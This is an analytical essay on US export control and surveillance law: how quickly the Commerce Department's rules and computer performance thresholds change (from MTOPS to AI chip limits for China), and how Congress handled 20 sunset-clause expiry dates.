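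The lapse also put the confidentiality of license applications in doubt. The 1979 act had shielded these applications, which contain trade secrets, from public records requests. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), a research group argued that this protection had expired with the act, but the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government.

One requirement in the 1979 act did become outdated. It told the Defense Department to keep a list of militarily critical technologies to guide decisions on what to control. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that the department no longer updated the list and that licensing officials did not use it for its original purpose. Congress dropped the requirement in 2018, along with a rule that controls imposed for foreign policy reasons expire each year unless the administration renews them and reports to Congress.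 The permanent statute therefore gives Congress fewer occasions to ask questions than the temporary one did.

The bureau also could not fix the structure around its regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* recounts criticism of the export control system as too strict, too lax, cumbersome and obsolete. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed merging the separate Commerce and State Department lists and creating one licensing agency, but neither change happened. Officials did move many minor parts from the State Department's list to the more lenient Commerce list, and the two agencies' combined license caseload fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018.

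### Why the rules change quickly

The 2018 act exempts most of the bureau's work from the general rulemaking statute, including its notice-and-comment requirement and the usual right to challenge a rule in court. The 1979 act had a similar exemption. During the lapse, the bureau relied on the exception for military and foreign affairs functions, which any agency can use.

The bureau usually makes large changes through interim final rules, which take effect at or soon after publication. It accepts comments afterward and can then revise a rule or leave it as it is.

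When the bureau chose to propose a rule first, it moved at an ordinary pace. In October 2003 it proposed new limits on exports of computer and microprocessor technology, and it made them final in November 2004. In November 2003 it proposed requiring exporters to apply for licenses electronically, but it had not issued a final rule by February 2006.

Many updates come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 exporting states that agree on a common list of dual-use goods to control. It replaced a Cold War committee whose members, unlike Wassenaar's, could block one another's exports. The group revises its list at a meeting each December, and the bureau then copies the changes into American regulations.

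| Wassenaar meeting | US rule | Months | US statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | December 2003 | 12 | Expired |
| December 2003 | April 2004 | 4 | Expired |
| December 2004 | July 2005 | 7 | Expired |
| December 2016 | August 2017 | 8 | Expired |
| December 2018 | May 2019 | 5 | In force |
| December 2019 | October 2020 | 10 | In force |

The 2019 and 2020 rules covered only selected new technologies, so they may make the bureau look faster in the later period than it was. Even so, the permanent statute made no obvious difference to the bureau's speed. The yearly meeting did more to keep the list current, because it required specialists from many countries to review the same entries. But the group decides by consensus, and agreement has been harder since Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

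Congress wrote the export control on commercial satellites into statute, which took the decision away from the president. Clinton had moved all commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. After a House investigation found that American companies had improperly given missile know-how to China, Congress put the satellites back on the munitions list, effective March 1999. They were the only category that Congress itself had placed there. Manufacturers complained of delays and lost sales, and foreign competitors advertised satellites free of American parts. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments recommended returning the decision to the president, and Congress did so in the defense act for 2013.

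The statutory assignment thus lasted about fourteen years, during which the bureau revised the rest of its list many times. Some of that delay came from a real disagreement about security, since many in Congress wanted the stricter treatment. But once Congress gave the decision back, the bureau published an interim rule on spacecraft in May 2014 and a final rule in January 2017, which reflected public comments and moved the James Webb Space Telescope to the Commerce list.

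### The technologies Congress wanted listed

The 2018 act also ordered the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and to require licenses for exporting them at least to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The bureau carried out this task slowly. Congress required notice and comment for it, though not for most of the bureau's work.

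In November 2018 the bureau published 14 broad categories, from artificial intelligence and robotics to brain-computer interfaces, and asked which technologies within them mattered. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow, and it settled on controlling particular items instead of whole categories. By June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, the results were modest:

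- The bureau had imposed one control without waiting for other countries, on software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery.
- It had added single-use chambers for growing biological cultures, along with 24 chemicals, because the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, had agreed on them.
- It had adopted 11 items from the Wassenaar meetings of 2018 and 2019, most of which it would presumably have adopted anyway.
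- It had proposed a control on software for machines that assemble genetic material.

On "foundational" technologies, the bureau had done no more than ask the public, in August 2020, what the term should cover. Members of Congress complained that the delay weakened the screening of foreign investments, which depends partly on the list.

This episode tests McGarity's argument about procedure better than a comparison with the HIPAA rules does, because the agency and the national security motive stay the same. The bureau moved faster when Congress did not require it to take comments. For example, after it put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei could still buy chips that foreign factories made with American tools. The bureau restricted those sales in May 2020 and tightened the restriction that August.

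Procedure is probably only part of the explanation. Deciding which uses of AI are essential to national security is much harder than naming a company, and a control on a broad technology puts the sales of many American firms at risk.

### From chips to remote access, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the bureau used its general authority to issue an interim final rule restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Most of the restrictions took effect within two weeks. The rule defined the chips partly by numerical performance limits, which made some later revisions necessary. The bureau expanded the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. That month it also added automated peptide synthesizers to the control list after another Australia Group agreement (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security December 2024*, 2024).

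| Interim final rule | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Expanded in 2023 and 2024 |
| April 2024 | Required more licenses for firearms exports | Revised in September 2025 |
| January 2025 | Set worldwide licensing tiers for AI chips, and controls on some AI model weights | Not enforced from May 2025; mostly deleted in November 2026 |
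| September 2025 | Extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Suspended in November 2025 |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely | Open for comment until January 19, 2027 |

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the shortest-lived. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that the bureau had sent a rule on AI exports for interagency review in early December and hoped to publish it that month. The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. Chipmakers and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

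The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule had also restated earlier guidance, so companies could not tell which parts still bound them. ECPA's 180-day rule lost its force because a court and the email providers stopped following it. In this case, the agency worked around its own regulation with an announcement, although it could have deleted the text at any time.

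It did so on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that dealt with remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. The 2018 act authorizes controls on exports, reexports and transfers of items within a country, but renting computing time does not move a chip. The bureau therefore regulated the shipment, and an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

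The remote-access rule is a real update because it corrects the assumption that whoever uses a chip must first import it. The bureau had identified this gap by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on rented computing power, but took three more years to act. An exemption from notice and comment removes one source of delay but leaves others, such as disagreement inside the government.

### What the speed costs

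The five interim rules issued from 2022 to 2026 did not all last. Two presidents of opposite parties kept and extended the 2022 chip controls because both wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing. The Diffusion Rule lacked that agreement and, like the FCC's broadband orders, did not survive a change of administration. The fast procedure let each administration write the rule it wanted but did not require the next one to keep it.

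This burdens businesses. Firearms manufacturers estimated that the April 2024 rule would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025). The manufacturers wanted the rule gone, but the bureau cited their estimate when it revised the rule seventeen months later. Exporters also need more help understanding which rules apply to them. The bureau's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts 35,516 telephone and email inquiries, about 15% more than the year before, though some of that rise may come from more trade or stricter enforcement.

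An interim rule can still improve through comments, as the satellite and firearms rules did. But the comments arrive after companies have begun to comply, and because the bureau's rules are exempt from ordinary court review, it has less reason to answer them than HHS or the FCC has. The bureau should keep the power to issue new controls on a specific product before taking comments, since a proposal to restrict a chip, for example, would give foreign buyers months to stock up. That argument is much weaker for a worldwide licensing system such as the Diffusion Rule, whose success depended on foreign governments and companies that had reason to object.

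The latest rule's authorship is a further problem for public scrutiny. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the bureau receives the comments. Data centers that already serve the affected customers must have a license by February 17, 2027, 29 days after the comment period closes.

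## Numbers over time: computer export thresholds

The chip controls of October 2022 define an advanced chip partly by numerical limits. The Commerce Department had been adjusting similar limits for whole computers since the early 1990s, so there is a long record of officials trying to keep them current.

A performance threshold is a speed above which a product needs a license, or some lighter check, before export. Thresholds predictably go out of date as ordinary machines get faster, and a limit that once applied only to supercomputers starts to cover office equipment.

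Until 2006 the unit for export thresholds was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design, and its actual speed varied with the task. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that in 1992 the Commerce Department treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer and required a license to export it. The department raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In 2004 most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000.

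### Three limits for one computer

In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy computers of any speed without a license, and countries in Tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most disputes were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, and military buyers up to 2,000. Anyone building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles needed a license for any computer.

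In the defense act of November 1997, Congress added a requirement that exporters notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a license.

In 1998, an exporter selling a 5,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese bank didn't need a license, because the machine was below the civilian limit, but had to notify the department and wait ten days. Selling the same server to a Chinese army institute required a license.

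The table gives the Tier 3 limits in MTOPS.

| Announced | Civilian license limit | Military license limit | Notification level | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | None | Jan. 1996 |
| Nov. 1997 (defense act) | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Act signed Nov. 18, 1997 |
| July 1, 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 | Civilian Aug. 3, 1999; others Jan. 23, 2000 |
| Feb. 1, 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | Notification Aug. 14, 2000 |
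| Aug. 3, 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Licenses Oct. 13, 2000; notification Feb. 26, 2001 |
| Jan. 10, 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Licenses Jan. 19, 2001; notification Mar. 20, 2001 |
| Jan. 2, 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Mar. 5, 2002 |

The separate military limit ended in October 2000. It had been based on the idea that eight-processor computers were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) explained that this was no longer true.

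### The 180-day wait

Congress passed the 1997 act after American computers turned up at military research sites abroad. Russia had obtained 16 IBM machines for the center where the Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb. A Chinese military institute in Changsha had a Sun Microsystems computer, which was returned to the United States the month the act became law.

The act set the notification level at 2,000 MTOPS but let the president raise it. The president first had to send Congress a report on how easily foreigners could get such computers elsewhere, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report, with no vote required in Congress. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, though computer exporters had asked for 30.

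All three levels that waited 180 days were, in the administration's judgment, nearly out of date when they took effect. The 6,500 level took effect on January 23, 2000, and nine days later the administration announced 12,500. That level took effect on August 14, eleven days after the administration announced 28,000. When the 28,000 level took effect in February 2001, the president had already reported the next level, 85,000, to Congress, and that level took effect 22 days later.

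The notification level for computer exports changed five times between January 2000 and March 2002 because Congress had delegated the power to change it. Without that delegation, an exporter in 2004 would have had to notify the government before shipping an ordinary desktop to India. ECPA's 180-day email rule, also a number in a statute, has not changed since 1986.

Congress was less careful with another requirement in the same act, which made officials check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country. In October 1999 it tied this threshold to the notification level so that the two would rise together. But in January 2002 officials still had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines no longer fast enough to be controlled. The House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

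### How fast the limit rose

The notification level rose from 2,000 MTOPS in November 1997 to 85,000 in March 2001, a 42.5-fold increase in 40 months. On average it doubled roughly every seven and a half months, while chip performance doubled about every eighteen. Had the level risen only as fast as chip performance, it would have reached about 9,300 MTOPS.

Much of the difference arises because Congress had set the notification level at the lower, military limit, so it had further to rise. The civilian limit rose about twelvefold, from 7,000 in January 1996 to 85,000 in January 2001. On average it doubled about every 17 months, close to the pace of chips, but it did not change for three and a half years and then rose four times in eighteen months.

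Manufacturers were also putting more processors in each computer. A desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip managed about 1,300 MTOPS in mid-1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Intel's Itanium chip, which reportedly prompted the 2002 increase, reached 6,500, five times as much. But the civilian limit rose more than fifteenfold between the 1999 and 2002 announcements, because a popular Itanium server had 32 processors and was rated at 190,000 MTOPS. The new limit was just high enough to let exporters sell that server to China without a license.

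### Whether the limit tracked risk

The Commerce Department openly adjusted its thresholds to follow the market. Its *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) said the key to effective controls was setting levels "just above" what risky buyers could get from non-American suppliers. When the department raised the military limit to 6,500, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) explained that computers up to that speed were so widely available that nobody could control them.

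The military uses of a given speed had not changed. Studies at Stanford University in 1995 and 1998 estimated the computing performance needed for various military tasks, and McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce the figures. Simulating a nuclear blast required about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, and the limit for all Tier 3 buyers passed that range in October 2000. Three-dimensional modeling for nuclear weapons required 46,000 to 76,000 MTOPS, which the limit passed three months later. The most demanding task on the list, processing signals from sonar arrays towed behind ships, required more than 120,000 MTOPS, which the limit passed in 2002.

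Critics made their case at a May 2000 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, printed as *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) testified that the executive branch had never explained which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. It had also relied on forecasts, and the limits it announced in July 1999 roughly matched the performance of computers with four and eight Intel processors that manufacturers expected to sell a year later. Johnson agreed that computers were getting faster everywhere, but pointed out that this was partly because the United States generally did not control exports of processors, most of which American companies supplied.

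Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, objected to the principle that Americans should be free to sell whatever foreigners sell. He noted that the United States had always designed its nuclear weapons on its fastest computers, and that Russia had announced plans to use its illegally imported machines the same way.

Dan Hoydysh, speaking for computer exporters, answered that the dispute was about business servers with two to eight processors. The supercomputer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had 9,632. He also said that four of the world's ten largest server makers were foreign.

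GAO was right to criticize the reasoning, because officials had good evidence of which computers buyers could get but little analysis of the harm those computers could do. But availability limits what any threshold can achieve, because a buyer who can assemble a computer from uncontrolled parts doesn't need to import one. Speed was also a weak measure of danger. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests. Relying on forecasts made sense too, since a limit based on current sales would have rested on data at least six months old by the end of the waiting period.

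A better process would have required publishing two figures with each change: the speed buyers could already obtain and the speed at which serious military uses began. Once the first figure passed the second, Congress would have known that the limit no longer protected against those uses and could have considered controlling processors or particular buyers instead.

### When the unit goes out of date

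Raising a threshold does not help if its unit measures the wrong thing. The 1995 Stanford study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Three reports in 2000 and 2001, from GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington research center, called for dropping it. GAO objected that the unit followed a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected. Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster, and a limit on each machine did not limit the cluster's total power.

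It took ten years after the Stanford study to replace the unit. A processor count was hard to define, and measures that included memory and connections required more confidential data from manufacturers. Other countries also had to agree. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the change might need approval from Congress, because the 1997 act referred to MTOPS. President Bush instead used the act's procedure for raising the level, and notified Congress in February 2006 of a new level of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

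That unit became inadequate in turn for AI chips, which mostly process shorter numbers, often 8 or 16 bits long. The October 2022 rule therefore measured individual chips by multiplying their operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau replaced this measure a year later with a more precisely defined version, total processing performance (TPP). A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

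### Chips designed to fit under a limit

In 2022 the bureau restricted a chip only if its performance reached 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, legally avoided the restriction by slowing that connection in versions for China while keeping their performance high. The bureau concluded that these chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, according to an account of the revised rule by CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

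In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced circuitry in square millimeters. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* described the new measure as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Without it, a company could have sold two chips rated at 2,400 TPP in place of one rated at 4,800.

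For example, a data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a license for China if its performance density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of up to about 338 square millimeters. If the area is between 338 and 625 square millimeters, the exporter must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Above 625, neither requirement applies. A designer can still avoid the controls, but only with a chip that is large for its performance.

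When its RTX 4090 gaming chip became subject to notification, Nvidia adapted again by selling China the RTX 4090D, which stays below the limit of 4,800 that PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* gives for consumer chips. It also designed a data center chip, the H20, to comply with the curbs. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, or its interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The Trump administration let sales resume later that year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia will resume sales of H20 processors in China*.

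A company that relies on a published threshold to determine what it may sell can lose billions when officials add another measure. But if officials never add one, engineers can design around the limit within a year.

The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a license, and two rules from 2026 added further numbers.

| Measure | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data center chip, 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of at least 5.92 | License for China |
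| Less powerful data center chip, 2023 | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification for China |
| Gaming chip, 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more | Notification for China |
| Chip seeking a license for China, Jan. 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case-by-case review in place of likely refusal |
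| Data center serving Chinese companies remotely, Nov. 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | License for the chips it uses |

According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the January limits seem narrowly tailored to two existing products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, whereas companies had designed chips to fit earlier limits. Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* that President Trump announced the easing on December 8, 2025, and that it took effect on January 15. The rule also has conditions that don't depend on a chip's specifications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed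 half the number sold for use in the United States.

The November limit applies to total computing power, which addresses the problem that clusters posed for MTOPS. An installation of 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each reaches the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters must add up the computing power of linked data centers, so splitting a large installation between two buildings doesn't avoid the rule. The firm suggests that companies consider commenting on both the limit and the method of adding.

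### Why the numbers kept moving

The president's power to raise the limits explains only part of the record. He had it throughout, yet the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 from January 1996 until August 1999. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it announced new ones roughly on schedule, in February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001. It had also said it expected to raise the limit for Tier 2, the countries of minor concern, to between 32,000 and 36,000, and it chose 33,000.

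Industry pressure was the other reason. The Arms Control Association reports that the 1999 revision followed months of lobbying by computer makers, who persuaded Republicans in Congress, including Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott, to demand the change. The administration had delayed it to avoid partisan attacks. Companies knew what their next machines could do and lost sales whenever the limit lagged behind the technology, so they complained early.

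That pressure mainly pushes the limit up, and it fades when the limit stops hurting sales. The limit stayed at 190,000 MTOPS for about four years after March 2002. In fiscal 2005 the Commerce Department approved only 13 licenses for high-performance computers, worth nearly $4.4 million, while American computer exports came to about $46.5 billion. A limit that affects so few sales may be sensibly narrow or nearly useless, and exporters have no reason to find out which.

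When the bureau tightens controls, industry provides more technical knowledge than pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that the bureau consulted its industry advisory committees on how to revise the chip limits, and simplified the calculations after commenters complained that they were complex. The bureau rejected a longer delay, explaining that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The 180-day wait in the 1997 act did not carry this risk because it applied only to loosening controls. A waiting period therefore suits a decision to raise a limit much better than a decision to lower one.

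The White House also wanted to adjust the limit automatically by tying it to chips that manufacturers sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. The Defense Department refused this indexing in the 1999 review, and Deputy Secretary John Hamre said the final version had met all the department's concerns. Indexing would have ended the long gaps between revisions, but it would also have removed the reviews in which the department could object.

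## Expiry dates compared: what happened at renewal

Unlike indexing, a sunset clause forces Congress to review a law or power, which ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has put such dates on surveillance powers, a copyright license for satellite television and the FCC's authority to auction the airwaves. It has had to decide what to do about them 20 times since 1994.

### What an expiry date is meant to do

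An ordinary statute stays in force until someone passes a bill to change it, while a statute with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters pass a bill to renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) treats this as the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. The difference is large in the gridlock model, because if one determined minority can block a law's repeal, a different minority can end the law at its expiry date by blocking renewal. During a debate on import duties in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. James Madison proposed an end date and won.

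Gersen sees three further benefits of expiry dates when lawmakers are uncertain. Lawmakers know more at renewal than they did at enactment. An overreaction to a frightening new risk has time to fade before the law becomes permanent. Lobbyists who expect to return in a few years have more reason to tell the truth. He compares the method to venture capital, where investors provide money in stages. But if the first version of a law was right, the expiry date only gives opponents an extra chance to end it.

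He also tests the common view that temporary laws waste effort. Suppose a permanent law takes 10 units of political effort to pass and one unit a year to protect from repeal. A temporary version takes 7 units to pass and 7 to renew three years later, and nobody tries to repeal it in between. Over three years the permanent law takes 13 units and the temporary one 14. But legislators care less about effort they will spend later. If they discount it by 10% for each year of delay, the totals become 12.4 for the permanent law and 12.1 for the temporary one. *Law and the Limits of Government*, a book on the same choice, is less flattering to legislatures. It argues that they like expiring laws because such laws reduce public opposition and push political costs onto later legislatures.

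Gersen also cautions that legislators may give a law little thought because it is temporary, and then give its renewal even less. In the late 1970s many states put expiry dates on their agencies, but the reviews took so much work for so little benefit that the idea soon fell out of favor. Kysar (2011) is more skeptical, arguing that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that supporters understate the costs.

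The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues for sunset clauses in laws about innovation in particular. She would treat such a law as a trial, and she considers the evaluation before the expiry date as important as the date itself. She answers the objection that expiring laws create uncertainty by arguing that a foreseeable change is easier to plan for than a sudden repeal.

The political scientists Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation*, treat expiry dates as a way for Congress to schedule its work when time is short. On the political science site Good Authority, they reported that renewals and spending bills made up the bulk of successful lawmaking in the first 20 months of the very partisan 2011–2012 Congress. Deadlines seemed to help members cooperate when they otherwise had trouble doing so. Hall, in *Authorizing Policy*, emphasizes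 that Congress leaves a policy alone between dates so that agencies can carry it out. A provision that technology overtakes in the first year of a five-year term may therefore wait four more years for an update.

### The outcomes of 20 expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set most of its new surveillance powers to expire on December 31, 2005. Two of them were extended long past that date: the business-records power, which let the FBI get a court order for records held by companies, and roving wiretaps, which let agents follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. A 2004 power to monitor terrorism suspects with no known ties to a group had the same later expiry dates.

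The second group is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the law it replaced. FISA, passed in 1978, generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause for each intelligence target in the United States. Under section 702, enacted in 2008, the court instead approves general procedures once a year, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies can then require American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Many of those messages are to or from Americans.

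The satellite license, created in 1988, let companies carry distant television stations to homes that could not receive a local one, without negotiating with every copyright owner. The auction authority dates from 1993.

The table treats extensions of a year or less as stopgaps and records what Congress eventually did. A provision that lapsed for only a few days before Congress renewed it counts as renewed. The first PATRIOT Act date takes up two rows because Congress treated some of the expiring powers differently from others.

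| Law | Expiry date | Outcome | Stopgaps | Main change | Answered new technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, 14 powers | Dec. 2005 | Made permanent | 2 | | |
| Business records, roving wiretaps | Dec. 2005 | Renewed with changes | Same 2 | Companies could challenge orders | No |
| Same powers | Dec. 2009 | Renewed unchanged | 3 | | |
| Same powers | June 2015 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Ended bulk collection of phone records | No |
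| Same powers | Dec. 2019 | Lapsed, Mar. 2020 | 1 | | |
| Protect America Act (before section 702) | Feb. 2008 | Lapsed | 1 | Replaced in July 2008 | |
| Section 702 | Dec. 2012 | Renewed unchanged | 0 | | |
| Section 702 | Dec. 2017 | Renewed with changes | 1 | Limits on FBI searches | No |
| Section 702 | Dec. 2023 | Renewed with changes | 1 | More companies covered; more limits on searches | Partly |
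| Section 702 | Apr. 2026 | Lapsed, June 2026 | 2 | | |
| Satellite license | Dec. 1994 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Ways to settle who qualified | No |
| Satellite license | Dec. 1999 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Local stations by satellite | Yes |
| Satellite license | Dec. 2004 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Rules for digital signals | Yes |
| Satellite license | Dec. 2009 | Renewed with changes | 4 | Rewritten for the end of analog TV | Yes |
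| Satellite license | Dec. 2014 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Rules for fee negotiations | No |
| Satellite license | Dec. 2019 | Made permanent | 0 | Much narrower license | |
| Auction authority | Sept. 1998 | Renewed with changes | 0 | Auctions for most licenses | No |
| Auction authority | Sept. 2007 | Renewed with changes | 0 | End date for analog TV | Yes |
| Auction authority | Sept. 2011 | Renewed with changes | 1 | Payments to TV stations that gave up airwaves | Yes |
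| Auction authority | Sept. 2022 | Lapsed, Mar. 2023 | 3 | Restored in July 2025 | |
| *Export control statute (not counted)* | Aug. 1994 and Aug. 2001 | Lapsed both times | | Permanent statute in 2018 | |

Congress renewed the law with real changes at 12 of the 20 expiry dates. It let four powers lapse, made two permanent and renewed two unchanged. The count excludes the export control row because it lists only that statute's best-known failures and none of its earlier renewals.

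These shares look very good next to ECPA's record, but lapses have become more common. Only one of the first 15 decisions ended in a lapse, compared with three of the last five. The gridlock model predicts this pattern for expiring laws once the parties move apart, because blocking a renewal bill ends the law.

The selection also makes sunset clauses look better than they are. Every law in the table grants a power or permission that a party important to legislators wants renewed, whether intelligence agencies, satellite companies or the Treasury, which receives the auction proceeds.

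### Whether the changes answered new technology

Six of the 12 renewals that changed the law did so at least partly because of new technology. These were five of the eight satellite and auction renewals and one of the four surveillance renewals. The coding involves judgment, because most of these laws did several things at once, but the difference between the two groups is large.

The satellite license is the strongest example in favor of expiry dates. In 1988 a satellite company could carry only a few big-city stations, so Congress wrote a license for distant stations. By 1999 satellites had enough capacity to send local stations back to their own cities, which the license did not cover, and Congress added a permanent license for that. The original license depended on whether a household could receive an analog signal of a certain strength. Full-power stations stopped analog broadcasts in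 June 2009, and Congress rewrote the test for digital signals in May 2010 because the license was expiring and the satellite companies needed it renewed.

Congress renewed the FCC's auction authority in budget laws in 2006 and 2012 because it wanted the auction revenue. Both laws also updated spectrum rules. The 2006 law set a final date for analog television so that the FCC could sell the airwaves this freed, and the 2012 law let the FCC pay broadcasters to give up channels for mobile service.

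The surveillance renewals mostly settled arguments about the government's conduct. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015 because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had revealed it two years earlier. The limits added in 2018 and 2024 concern how the FBI searches section 702 data for Americans' messages. These were real changes that privacy groups had sought, but Congress made them in response to scandal rather than new technology.

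A scheduled review can also miss the outdated part of a law. One of the 14 PATRIOT Act powers extended ECPA's stored-message rules to voicemail. Congress reviewed that provision on schedule in 2005 and 2006 and made it permanent without changing the 180-day limit.

### The provider definition of 2024

One change to surveillance law did respond to changes in technology. Section 702 lets the government demand help only from an "electronic communication service provider". The 2008 definition covered phone companies, email services, firms that store or process data for the public, and any other communication service provider with access to messages.

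A company that received a demand argued that it was none of these. *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, confirms that the surveillance court agreed in 2022 and that the government appealed. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. Both courts' published opinions hide what the company does, but NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill* cites sources who said it was a data center service, which does not let its users send or receive messages. In 2008 a drafter could reasonably have assumed that whoever held the messages also ran the service. That assumption failed once companies kept their systems in other firms' buildings.

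Congress responded in April 2024, the year after the appeal ended. The renewal act dropped the word "communication" and covered any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores messages. It exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and places of public accommodation such as hotels. In the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record, the Senate Intelligence Committee called the new wording a technical modification that addressed "unforeseen changes in electronic communications technology" since 2008.

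The new wording covered much more than the gap it was meant to close. A coalition letter published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the House adopted it "in a highly rushed process" and that it could reach almost any American business. ZwillGen, analyzing similar language in an earlier bill, listed data centers, business landlords and shared workspaces, and thought the word "custodian" might even cover cleaning services. The Senate committee evidently saw the problem, since its statement, printed 12 days after the act became law, said Congress meant the definition to cover only the type of provider in the court case. The Justice Department had promised a classified list of the companies involved, with reports every six months, and the committee promised to write the limit into the next intelligence bill.

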